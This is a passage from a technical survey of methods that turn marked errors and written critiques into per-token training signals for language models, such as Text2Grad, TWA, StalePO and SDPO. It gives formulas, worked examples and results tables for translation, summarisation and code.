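| Summaries: ROUGE-L, overlap with a human summary | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
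| Code: problems solved at the first attempt, average of four tests | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Open-ended questions: AlpacaEval, how often a judge prefers the answer to a reference | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

Text2Grad beat PPO on all three tasks, and each training step took only 9% to 11% longer. It also beat PPO when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with a different policy, Mistral 7B.

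The version without explanations performs worse than PPO on code and on AlpacaEval, so marking phrases alone is not enough to improve on PPO. Writing the critique first seems to help GPT-4o choose better phrases, although it also gives the reward model more text to learn from.

Some of Text2Grad's gain over PPO may come from better feedback rather than from locating the faults, because the two methods' reward models were trained on different data. PPO's was trained on pairs of better and worse outputs, while Text2Grad's was trained on GPT-4o's detailed critiques. A fairer test would give PPO the sum of Text2Grad's token rewards for each output, so that the methods differed only in whether rewards were assigned to particular tokens.

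Marking more tokens doesn't necessarily help. Text2Grad gives a non-zero reward to about 30% of the tokens in a summary. In another version, Wang and colleagues had the tokens labelled one by one, and about 70% got a non-zero reward, many of them verbs and function words such as "the". That version's ROUGE-L was 0.196, barely above the model's 0.195 before reinforcement learning. The result shows that labelling most tokens can be useless if most of the labels have little to do with the text's faults. It doesn't establish 30% as the right amount, because the two versions also differ in how the labeller chose the tokens.

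With human feedback in place of GPT-4o's, ROUGE-L was 0.286, almost as high as the full method's 0.291. Wang and colleagues also tried unequal rewards within a phrase, but favouring nouns and verbs lowered ROUGE-L to 0.237, and favouring the earliest tokens lowered it to 0.253.

### An omission blamed on words that are present

Wang and colleagues illustrate the labelling with a summary of a post about an unpublished novel. GPT-4o's critique is that the summary "omits key information" about a character's fear that the manuscript may be rejected. The model then lists "200 page unpublished novel" as a good phrase, and "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor ones.

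Neither of the poor phrases has anything to do with rejection, and the critique doesn't call either of them wrong. GPT-4o probably chose them because of how the instructions define poor phrases. The definition covers phrases that harm the summary through inaccuracy, redundancy or poor wording, but also those that are "less important and replaceable with more critical content". Since the problem was an omission, GPT-4o could mark whichever phrases seemed most expendable.

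This is defensible if the summary has no room left, because something must be cut to make room for the fear of rejection. But penalizing the two phrases only makes them less likely, and the model may replace them with another minor detail. If GPT-4o often handles omissions this way, the policy will learn to avoid accurate details that happened to be near an omission.

GPT-4o could have left the list of poor phrases empty, as the instructions allow. The omission would then have had no effect on training, but no accurate phrase would have been marked as poor because of it.

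Omissions in code can be easier to place. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a program has to decide whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. The reward model's critique is that the program never checks the two joined strings, and the marked span is a loop that goes through the first string alone. This loop has to change because it is where the missing check should be. After one training step, the policy rewrote only the marked lines, and the program passed its tests.

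### Testing whether a span matches its objection

In Text2Grad, GPT-4o writes the critique before listing the phrases, so it may choose phrases that fit the critique, whether or not they prompted the objection. People can do the same when they have to give examples after making a general complaint.

One way to find out is to change only the blamed words and have the critic read the text again. If "July" becomes "June", the complaint about the month should disappear and the other three should remain. The test also needs a control in which "July" stays and some other words change, because critics don't always repeat a complaint. If the critic complains about the month in eight of ten readings after the control edit but in only one of ten after the correction, it very probably objected to "July". If the complaint still appears in seven of ten readings after the correction, the critic probably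 objected to something else.

The edit should change as little else as possible. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives suitable rules for a related experiment, in which a model rewrites scientific sentences to claim more than the evidence supports. The model must make exactly one edit of a given type, keep the facts and register the same, and stay close to the original length. Without such rules, a critic might drop an objection because the new version is shorter or reads better.

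In Text2Grad's novel example, deleting "first time author" and "finding a good editor" would still leave the fear of rejection unmentioned, so the objection should remain. Mentioning the fear while keeping both phrases should remove the objection. These results would show that neither phrase was the reason for it.

The critic should list the objections that remain, because the overall verdict may not change when a single fault is removed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this problem in decisions made by fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model's explanation that the assets are too high is correct, but if the family reduces them and applies again, it will still be refused because it owns a home.

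A change reverses such a decision only if it affects every independent reason for it. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V examined, addressing a single correct reason could not overturn 95% to 100% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. Similarly, correcting "July" leaves three other faults in the forum summary, so a critic who only had to call it good or bad might call it bad both before and after the correction. A single objection can also apply to several places in the text. If the summary had mentioned July twice, the complaint about the month would still apply until both mentions were corrected.

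Arunkumar V also found that language models asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct approved nearly all of them, including many that would not help the applicant. A strong model noticed the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The people who checked Text2Grad's phrases answered a question more like the first, which was more lenient. They might have rejected more phrases if they had to decide whether changing those words would address the complaint.

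In translation, *MQM-APE* (2024) comes closest to the proposed test. A language model lists the errors in a translation, and an editing model repairs each one separately, using its span and category. If the model has marked "Jerry" as a mistranslation of another name, for instance, the editor changes "Jerry went to the bookstore" to "Mike went to the bookstore". A language model then compares each repaired version with the original, and the method discards any error whose repair brings no improvement:

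$$\mathcal{E}^* = \{\, e_i \in \mathcal{E} : V(x, y_i) > V(x, y) \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the list of errors, $x$ the source, $y$ the translation, $y_i$ the version with error $e_i$ repaired, and $V$ the quality according to the comparing model. The method tests for an improvement, so a useful repair can pass even when other errors remain. But testing whether the error mattered is not quite the same as testing whether the span was in the right place. If the mark is on "went" and the editor also corrects "Jerry", the translation improves and the method keeps the misplaced mark.

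Other researchers plant a fault in a known place and check whether a judge finds it. For *C2-Faith* (2026), a language model replaced one step in a correct mathematical solution with a plausible step that didn't follow, and left the others unchanged. Judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% depending on the type of edit. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a stricter standard for explanations. A judge gets credit only for naming the planted error, not for a general remark that the other answer is better or a complaint about something else.

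Longer texts seem to be harder. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes a test that changes one part of a paper's reasoning, with harmless edits as a control. Human annotators confirmed that 88% of the reasoning changes were made correctly, but the automatic reviewers failed to detect the faults. A reviewer that writes the same criticism whether or not the reasoning is sound can't be basing that criticism on the reasoning, even if it quotes the relevant passage.

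In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The summaries stayed the same, but some judges saw no labels, while others saw correct labels, swapped labels, or credible-sounding but meaningless badges. The judges' explanations shifted substantially with the labels, which shouldn't have mattered. A judge that does this is justifying a verdict it based partly on the label.

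Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by having judges write notes on each summary, with supporting quotations from the source, before scoring it. The judges could not change these notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them. A critic whose objections are used in training could work in the same order, quoting the faulty words with each objection and scoring only at the end. It would also need the option to write "no span" when it objects to a missing fact or a poor tone. Otherwise it would have to quote something, and would again mark accurate phrases like "first time author" as faulty.

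## From marked spans to a weight on each token

Suppose someone has marked "Spanish" as an error in the translation "I don't speak Spanish!". The most cautious way to use the mark is to skip that word and train the model on the rest. A trainer can also lower the probability of "Spanish" after "I don't speak", or use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new translations and gets a negative reward whenever it makes the mistake.

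Skipping a word and lowering its probability both work on a fixed collection of texts, and one formula covers them. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives token $t$ in its context, and $w_t$ is the token's weight, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p_t$$

If every token has a weight of 1, this is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the whole text, including its mistakes. With a weight of 0 on "Spanish", the model isn't trained to produce that word, and a negative weight trains the model to make it less likely.

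### First attempts with human marks

*Correct Me If You Can* tried both kinds of weight. Ten students, most of them studying translation, marked errors in some machine translations of TED talks and corrected others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The researchers then used about 1,000 marked sentences to adapt an English–German model. They measured the result with TER, which here is the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the output into a reference translation.

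TER fell from 58.6 to 57.5 when good words had a weight of 1 and marked words had a weight of 0, and to 57.4 when the weights were 0.5 and −0.5. Training on a similar number of corrected sentences also gave 57.4. Collecting a fifth of those corrections takes about as long as collecting all the marks, and training on that fifth gave a TER of 57.9.

Random marks scored 58.1, so it mattered which words the annotators marked. Another control gave every token in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of marked words, and scored 57.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing how good each sentence was, while knowing which words were wrong added only about 0.2 points.

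*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used marked errors in reinforcement learning. Annotators marked spans in long answers to factual questions, but seldom agreed on the exact boundaries. They agreed much more often on whether a sentence contained a factual error (92% of sentences) and whether a clause was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent (83% of clauses). The researchers therefore trained one reward model to score sentences and another to score clauses. A third scored whole answers for missing information, since an omission has no words to mark.

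This made the labels more reliable, but correct words were also blamed for errors in the same clause. Annotators preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained on overall preferences in 30.5% of cases, preferred the other model's in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

### Training with Annotations

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues introduced Training with Annotations (TWA), which fine-tunes a translation model directly on MQM marks, without a reward model. In their example, the translation should be "Give me an example of a blessing in adversity", but a system wrote "Give me a story about a blessing in disguise". An annotator marked "a story about" and "disguise". TWA treats the parts of the sentence as follows:

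| Part of the translation | Annotation | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Give me | no error | raises its probability |
| a story about | error | lowers the probability of the span |
| a blessing in | no error, but follows one | none |
| disguise | error | lowers the probability of the span |

TWA lowers the probability $p$ of the marked text with the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$. The loss is zero when the model would never write that text and grows as the text becomes more likely.

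Applying this loss to each marked token separately can penalize tokens that aren't mistakes. Suppose the marked word is "disguise", which the model writes as two tokens, "dis" with a probability of 0.2 and then "guise" with a probability of 0.99. The mistake is "dis". After "a blessing in dis", "guise" is almost the only sensible continuation, so the model should keep predicting it there.

How strongly training pushes on each token depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's logit, the raw number from which the model computes the token's probability $p$. For the loss on a single token, that derivative is $p$. The training step therefore pushes the logit of "dis" down by 0.2 and that of "guise" by 0.99, both scaled by the learning rate, so the half of the word that is not at fault gets nearly five times the penalty.

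TWA applies the loss once to the whole span, using the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$L_{\text{span}} = -|w| \log(1 - P), \qquad P = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t$$

The downward push on each token's logit is then

$$|w| \, \frac{P}{1-P} \, (1 - p_t)$$

For "disguise", $P$ is 0.2 × 0.99, or 0.198. With $|w| = 1$, the push is about 0.198 on "dis" and 0.002 on "guise". The push on "guise" is much smaller because the factor $1 - p_t$ is close to zero for any token that the model was almost certain to write.

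The weight $|w|$ is the MQM penalty, so if "disguise" is a major error, both pushes become five times as large.

### When the wrong token takes the push

The span loss also works fairly well when the marked span includes correct words. Suppose someone marks "speak Spanish" when only "Spanish" is wrong, and the model gave "speak" a probability of 0.9 and "Spanish" 0.3. Separate losses would push "speak" down by 0.9 and "Spanish" by 0.3, while the span loss pushes them down by 0.04 and 0.26.

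This works because "Spanish" was the less likely of the two words. Suppose instead that the mark covers "fluent Spanish" in "We don't speak fluent Spanish", and that the model gave "fluent" a probability of 0.1 and "Spanish" 0.9. Only "Spanish" is wrong, but the loss pushes "fluent" down by 0.09 and "Spanish" by only 0.01. In effect, the method assumes that the mistake is the least likely token in the span. That is often a reasonable guess, but it fails when the model gave the wrong token a high probability.

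Long spans cause another problem. If a marked span has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the whole span has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The push on each token is then about 0.0005, compared with 0.5 if each token had its own loss. Multiplying the smaller push by 5 for a major error raises it only to about 0.0025.

A model that would write a marked span only once in a thousand attempts may still write the first wrong token half the time, and might then make the same mistake in slightly different words. If such improbable spans are ignored, marks over whole clauses or invented sentences have almost no effect, even though they often record the worst errors.

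Zhang and colleagues checked what the model had learned by comparing how it ranked each token before and after training. In some spans one token fell in rank, and in others several did. They argue that no simple set of rules could have produced these patterns. However, they don't report a run with a separate unlikelihood loss for each token, so only arithmetic supports the advantage in the "disguise" example.

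They did test the span loss against a negative likelihood loss, $\log P$, which amounts to giving the marked tokens a negative weight in ordinary fine-tuning. Its push on a token is $1 - p_t$, so it also barely pushes on "guise". But the push gets stronger as a token becomes less likely, and the loss has no lower limit, so training can keep suppressing a word that the model has already stopped using. This loss did much worse on MetricX, an automatic measure of translation errors on which lower is better. It scored 3.48 for English–German and 4.73 for Chinese–English, compared with 2.94 and 4.09 for the unlikelihood loss.

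A negative reward in reinforcement learning produces the same push of $1 - p_t$, but the danger is smaller because the model trains on its own samples. Once the probability of "Spanish" has fallen to 0.01, the model writes the word in only about one of a hundred samples, so the penalty rarely applies. With a fixed collection of texts, the penalty applies on every pass, however unlikely the word has become.

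### Good words after a bad one

Zhang and colleagues call the tokens that follow an error off-trajectory. If training works, the model will rarely write "Give me a story about", so there is little use in teaching it how that sentence continues. TWA therefore trains the model to imitate a translation only up to its first error, but still penalizes any later errors.

In "I don't speak Spanish!", the first word is wrong, so TWA doesn't reinforce any of the sentence. It penalizes "I" and "Spanish" and ignores "don't" and "speak". This isn't entirely consistent, since "Spanish" also follows a mistake. Penalizing "Spanish" can still be useful if what the model learns after "I don't speak" generalizes to "We don't speak", but then reinforcing "don't" and "speak" could generalize too.

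The rule can also leave most of a long text unused. The training translations averaged about 40 tokens. In a 500-token document with one error at token 20, the model would have only the first 19 tokens to imitate.

### What each part of the method contributed

Zhang and colleagues started with two models of 602 million parameters each and trained one on about 28,000 English–German translations and the other on about 31,000 Chinese–English translations. The translations came from WMT 2020 and 2021, with roughly ten for each source text. Many systems had produced them, and on average they were better than the starting models' own translations.

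One of the comparisons is with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The researchers formed the pairs by comparing total MQM penalties, so DPO used the same annotations without their locations. The table gives MetricX scores:

| Training | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| DPO | 3.79 | 4.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on everything | 3.57 | 4.25 |
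| Skipping the marked tokens | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Penalizing the marked spans | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| Also skipping good text after an error (full TWA) | 2.94 | 4.09 |

For English–German, TWA improves on plain fine-tuning by 0.63 points. Skipping the marked tokens accounts for 0.09 of this and penalizing them for another 0.16. The remaining 0.38 comes from leaving out text that nobody had marked as wrong. For Chinese–English, leaving out that text didn't change the MetricX score and slightly lowered the score on COMET, the other measure. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the two language pairs differ.

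The gain for English–German may have less to do with context than the term "off-trajectory" implies. Because training stops at the first error, the model learns to imitate every word of a flawless translation but almost none of one with an early mistake, which shifts the training towards better translations.

A simpler experiment supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues added human reference translations to the data, removed every translation with a marked error, and fine-tuned on the rest. The resulting model scored 2.95 for English–German, compared with 2.88 for TWA on the full data and 3.16 for plain fine-tuning. Its difference from TWA is statistically significant but small. The marks are more valuable when flawless texts are scarce, since TWA scored 2.94 without any references.

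Both measures are automatic, and no human readers compared the trained models' translations. MetricX was trained on the WMT 2020 and 2021 annotations, so it may give higher scores to a model that avoids whatever those annotators disliked. The version of COMET used here was not trained on them, and its English–German score also improves, from 0.481 with plain fine-tuning to 0.507 with TWA. For Chinese–English, DPO and TWA are level on MetricX, but on COMET DPO scores 0.113 and TWA 0.277.

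### How far back a reward reaches

TWA learns from translations that other systems wrote years earlier. In reinforcement learning, the marks apply to the model's current outputs, but a program has to mark each new one. The marks also tend to affect more than the marked words.

In PPO, the advantage of a token includes rewards that come later in the text:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t} \big( r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} - V_k \big)$$

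Here $r_k$ is the reward at token $k$, and the baseline $V_k$ is the second network's prediction, made just before token $k$, of the rewards still to come. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are at most 1 and determine how quickly a reward's effect on earlier tokens shrinks with distance.

Suppose $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, a common value, and one token has a reward of −1. Before training subtracts the baseline, the blame spreads like this:

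| Distance before the marked token | Share of the −1 reward |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | −1.00 |
| 1 token | −0.95 |
| 10 tokens | −0.60 |
| 20 tokens | −0.36 |
| 50 tokens | −0.08 |

In a long text, these shares add up to about −20, so the marked token gets only about a twentieth of the total penalty, and the tokens after it get none. A purely local weighting would assign −1 to the marked token and 0 to every other token.

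The baseline removes much of this spread on average, though not in each sample. Suppose the model writes "Spanish" after "We don't speak" 30% of the time, and only "Spanish" has a reward of −1. A perfect baseline predicts −0.3 before the word. With $\gamma$ at 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.95, "speak" gets an advantage of −0.67 when "Spanish" follows and +0.29 when another word does. Weighted by how often each happens, these average to zero, but each sample still pushes the probability of "speak" up or down. A single score for the whole text causes the same noise, while a local weight avoids it by leaving "speak" alone in every sample.

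The error sometimes starts at an earlier word. In the German burrata sentence, *habe* rules out the correction *eingetreten*. If the annotator marks only *eingegeben*, a local weight does not apply to *habe*, but a reward that extends to earlier tokens does, and its effect lasts because *habe* makes the mistake more likely.

How far a reward should reach depends on where the rewards are placed. Wu and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. The best value was 0.99 when the only reward came at the end of the text, and 0.95 when each sentence or clause had its own reward. Since 0.95 was the lowest value they tried, an even shorter reach might have worked better for the sentence and clause rewards.

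They placed each reward on the last token of its sentence or clause, so they couldn't have used purely local weights. With such weights, the penalty for a false sentence would apply only to its full stop. *PAMT* (2026), which presents a method for translation models that work in several written steps, avoids this by dividing each step's reward evenly among the step's tokens. The method rewards a step for making the reference translation more predictable. Earlier tokens still share in the rewards of later steps.

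Wang and colleagues define Text2Grad's update with a purely local weight for each token, but they train with PPO advantages, so a penalty on "July" also affects the words before it.

### Turning severities into rewards

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used the tagger xCOMET to mark errors in each new translation during training. They converted the severity labels into a reward for every token and trained with PPO. Each token in a marked word gets the same reward, so an error that covers more tokens counts for more, unlike in MQM.

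They tried five ways of converting severities into rewards for English–French. The last column gives the results on COMET-22, an automatic measure from the same family as xCOMET. Higher scores are better. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 86.01.

| Conversion | No error | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
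| MQM reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Gradual | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Gradual reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the gradual scale improved on supervised fine-tuning. It never gives a negative reward, and even a critical error gets 1 point. This can still discourage errors because PPO compares each reward with the expected reward. If the word after "speak" usually gets 8 points, the 2 points for "Spanish" are fewer than expected, so training makes "Spanish" less likely there.

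Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to the smaller steps between severities, since abrupt changes in reward can destabilize training. This explanation fits the failure of the reversed MQM scale, whose rewards are also never negative but drop from 25 to 5 for a minor error.

An all-positive scale also favours longer translations. Each additional correct token adds 8 points, so "We do not speak any Italian" can score higher than "We don't speak Italian" without being a better translation. On the MQM scale, an extra correct word adds nothing. Ramos and colleagues expect PPO's limit on the size of each update to reduce this bias. The limit slows the model's drift towards longer translations but doesn't remove the extra reward for them.

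They also compared token rewards with a single reward for the whole translation, computed from the same xCOMET spans. For English–German, training with the single reward scored 87.10 on COMET-22, and training with token rewards scored 88.27. This comparison comes close to changing only the placement of the rewards, which is the fairer test that Text2Grad lacked.

However, the scale may also have changed. The token rewards used the gradual scale, while the name of the single reward, xCOMET-MQM, suggests MQM weights. For English–French, token rewards on the MQM scale scored 85.97, no better than the single reward's 86.08. So at least some of the token rewards' advantage may come from the scale. A run with a single reward on the gradual scale would show whether it does.

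The difference between token rewards and a single reward was smaller in human ratings than in automatic measures. Two professional translators scored 200 English–German translations from WMT 2018 on a scale from 0 to 100. The first translator's scores averaged 66.9 for token rewards and 66.8 for a single reward, and the second's averaged 56.1 and 57.6. In a second test, on WMT 2024 texts with a stronger model, token rewards averaged 82.6, which was 2.3 points higher than a single reward. The gap was larger for longer texts, as one would expect if a single score becomes noisier with length.

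All of this depends on xCOMET's marks, many of which don't match those of human annotators. Machine Translate lists a WMT 2026 paper on Chinese–Malay translation that examines whether such marks are useful for credit assignment at all.

Some recent translation systems still use one reward for the whole output. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with GRPO on a language model's scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, uses the average of two measures of overlap with a reference translation. Measuring overlap requires only the reference, not an error detector that works in each language.

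### Corrections of a model no longer in use

Companies often have large collections of corrected translations, but most of the corrections were made to the output of older systems. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) stud 

ies this problem at Amazon. An editor who corrects a weak translation keeps much of its wording, so the result can be worse overall than a newer model's unaided translation. It may still be better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide.

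In the Hindi data, editors relied heavily on the old text. Their corrections were closer to the old system's output than to the new model's in 55.3% of segments, and closer to the new model's in only 23.7%. Imitating these corrections would teach the new model to write more like the old system.

A pair of translations can show where an error is, even though nobody marked any spans in this data. If an editor changes "We don't speak Spanish" to "We don't speak Italian", the first three words have the same contexts in both versions. DPO trains on the difference between the two versions' log-probabilities, so the terms for these words cancel and only those for "Spanish" and "Italian" remain. If the editor changes the first word, every later word has a different context and nothing cancels exactly.

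DPO widens the gap between the correction and the old output, but it doesn't control whether their probabilities rise or fall. It can therefore make an inferior correction more likely. StalePO tries to lower both, and the old output more. Let $r_w$ be the change in the log-probability of the correction since training began, multiplied by a constant, and $r_l$ the same for the old output. Leaving aside a further term, the method minimizes

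$$\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, both changes are zero, and the loss pushes down only the old output. Once the old output has fallen to $r_l = -1$, the loss pushes it down by 0.20 and begins to push the correction down as well, by 0.05.

Lowering the probability of both versions could also make the model less likely to write the words they share with good translations. StalePO therefore adds a penalty whenever the model becomes less likely to write the translation it produced before training. Another term measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved from the original ones, at every position in the correction and in that earlier translation. This term limits changes at each token but, unlike an error mark, doesn't identify which token is wrong.

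Dhaipule and colleagues tested the method on GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. They used about 24,000 Hindi corrections, selected for conversational wording and better punctuation, and 10,000 unselected Turkish ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked translations for seven kinds of problem, including style, fluency and accuracy. The table shows the change in the share of Hindi translations that passed all seven checks:

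| Training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| Lowering both versions | +0.6 |
| Lowering both, protecting the model's own translation | +7.4 |
| StalePO, which also limits changes at each token | +14.9 |

Professional translators who checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points. Claude's checks found a gain of 4.6 points for Turkish, which had no human evaluation. Company policy kept the pass rates secret, so readers can't tell how many translations still failed. The results come from a single training run.

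Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts of the method are necessary. Each part alone had almost no effect, but they don't report a variant that protects the model's own translation and limits changes at each token without lowering both versions.

The Hindi gains were mostly in style and fluency, while the share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to Claude and 3.5 according to the translators. Most of the new accuracy errors were minor cases of the model leaving words untranslated. The style guide prefers everyday English loanwords to formal Hindi vocabulary, so the model may have taken that preference too far.

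TWA and StalePO treat unmarked or uncorrected text in opposite ways because their data differs. The WMT translations were better than the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, so imitating their good parts made sense. The old corrections at Amazon were mostly worse than the new model's own translations. A model trained with TWA on marked outputs from an outdated system could get worse by imitating the unmarked words, even if the marks were perfectly accurate.

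## Letting the model find the fault by rereading with the critique

Marked spans come from annotators or an error detector. A newer group of methods uses the model itself instead. The model writes an answer and a critic comments on it. A program then adds the critique to the model's prompt and recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. The methods treat tokens that have become much less probable as the errors.

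Researchers call the model with the critique in its prompt the self-teacher, and the same model without the critique the student. Self-distillation trains the student by moving its probabilities towards the self-teacher's, so the model learns to write as if the critique were in its prompt.

### A fall in probability

If $f$ is the critique, the signal for token $y_t$ is its log-probability with the critique minus its log-probability without it:

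$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At this stage, the model only computes probabilities for an answer that already exists, which is much faster than generating one.

Suppose a critic writes that "I don't speak Spanish!" names the wrong language and changes who is speaking. With invented probabilities, the signal might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the critique | Probability with it | Signal |
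|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| don't | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| speak | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 |
| ! | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.22 |

The two large drops are on the two wrong words, although the critique quotes neither. There is also a small drop on the exclamation mark, although the critic didn't object to it.

The same calculation works for words the model didn't write. If the critique raises the probability of "Italian" after "I don't speak" from 0.60 to 0.93, the signal for "Italian" is +0.44. The method can therefore suggest a replacement, which a mark on "Spanish" can't do.

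The method also works well for words made of several tokens. If "disguise" is the wrong word, a critique hardly changes the probability of "guise" after "dis", so the method assigns the error to "dis".

### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

The best-known version is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced in January 2026. It repeats these steps:

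1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. A program or a judge gives feedback on each answer, such as an error message with a line number.
3. A program builds the self-teacher's prompt. Besides the question, it can contain a correct answer that the model has already produced and the feedback on the failed attempt. It ends with an instruction to solve the original question correctly.
4. The model computes the probabilities of the old answer's tokens, and of the likeliest alternatives at each position, with and without the additions.
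5. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's at every position.

In one example, the model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Only a few tokens lose much probability, all in the expression that sets the range.

Step 5 minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At a given position, let $p_v$ be the student's probability for word $v$, $A_v$ the word's signal and $D$ the divergence. The training step then pushes the word's logit by

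$$p_v \,(A_v + D)$$

In the running example, suppose the probability of "Spanish" falls from 0.30 to 0.02, that of "Italian" rises from 0.60 to 0.93, and that of all other words together falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The divergence is 0.62. The push is −0.63 on "Spanish", +0.63 on "Italian" and −0.01 on the rest. An ordinary penalty on "Spanish" would also have raised "French".

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems with Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right, they gave the self-teacher correct answers from the same group. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy on these tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

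They also ran the comparison that Text2Grad lacks, giving every token in an answer the average of the signal over that answer. This keeps the information in the feedback but discards its location. The averaged version beat GRPO by a clear margin but did worse than the full method, so both the richer feedback and its placement on particular tokens help.

What the self-teacher's prompt contains matters a great deal. After 60 training steps on the programming problems, the results were:

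| Added to the self-teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test results and error messages | 39.9% |
| A correct answer by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 44.5% |

The error messages are the closest thing here to a critique, and on their own they helped less than a correct answer. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt did harm because it made the self-teacher more likely to repeat that attempt. When Hübotter and colleagues had the untrained self-teacher write new programs, 30.0% produced the same test output as the failed attempt if the prompt included that attempt, compared with 10.1% if it didn't.

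SDPO depends on how well a model can use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. However, the self-teacher doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on single hard problems, most of which the initial self-teacher never solved. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model. A model can apparently use feedback to improve its program well before it can write a correct one.

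### Learning from the second attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have a large model criticize the first answer. The model in training then writes a second answer with the critique in its prompt, and training makes that second answer more likely in response to the original prompt alone. They do not re-score the first answer.

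The weight on the second answer is its score minus the average score of the first answers. If the first translations of the Italian sentence average 70 and the revision "We don't speak Italian." scores 95, every token of the revision gets a weight of +25. If the baseline were instead the average score of the second answers, every weight would be zero whenever the critiques made all the revisions equally good.

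This gives up on locating the fault, since "speak" gets the same weight as "Italian". Song and colleagues are in fact sceptical of turning critiques into rewards for spans, because that reduces the text to the same kind of numbers as ordinary reinforcement learning. Their second method trains the model to predict what the critic will write about its answer. The table compares both methods with GRPO, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

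| Task | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500, competition problems | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench, stories scored from 1 to 10 by a model | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, learning from revisions worked less well on both the puzzle and the mathematics problems, so the content of the critique mattered. The stories are also useful evidence because Hübotter and colleagues didn't use SDPO to train models on open-ended writing.

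### A critique that follows the model's own steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, asked which kind of feedback makes the best self-teacher. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes its solutions in numbered steps, on 282 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. They compared three kinds of training:

- GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer and no other feedback.
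- Self-distillation with a reference solution, written by a stronger model without regard to the student's attempt.
- Self-distillation with a matched critique. A model with 32 billion parameters reads the student's attempt and the reference solution. It copies the correct steps, replaces the first wrong step and finishes the solution in the student's notation.

They then had each trained model solve 30 other problems 12 times:

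| Training | Correct answers | Problems where the most common answer was correct | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Matched critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

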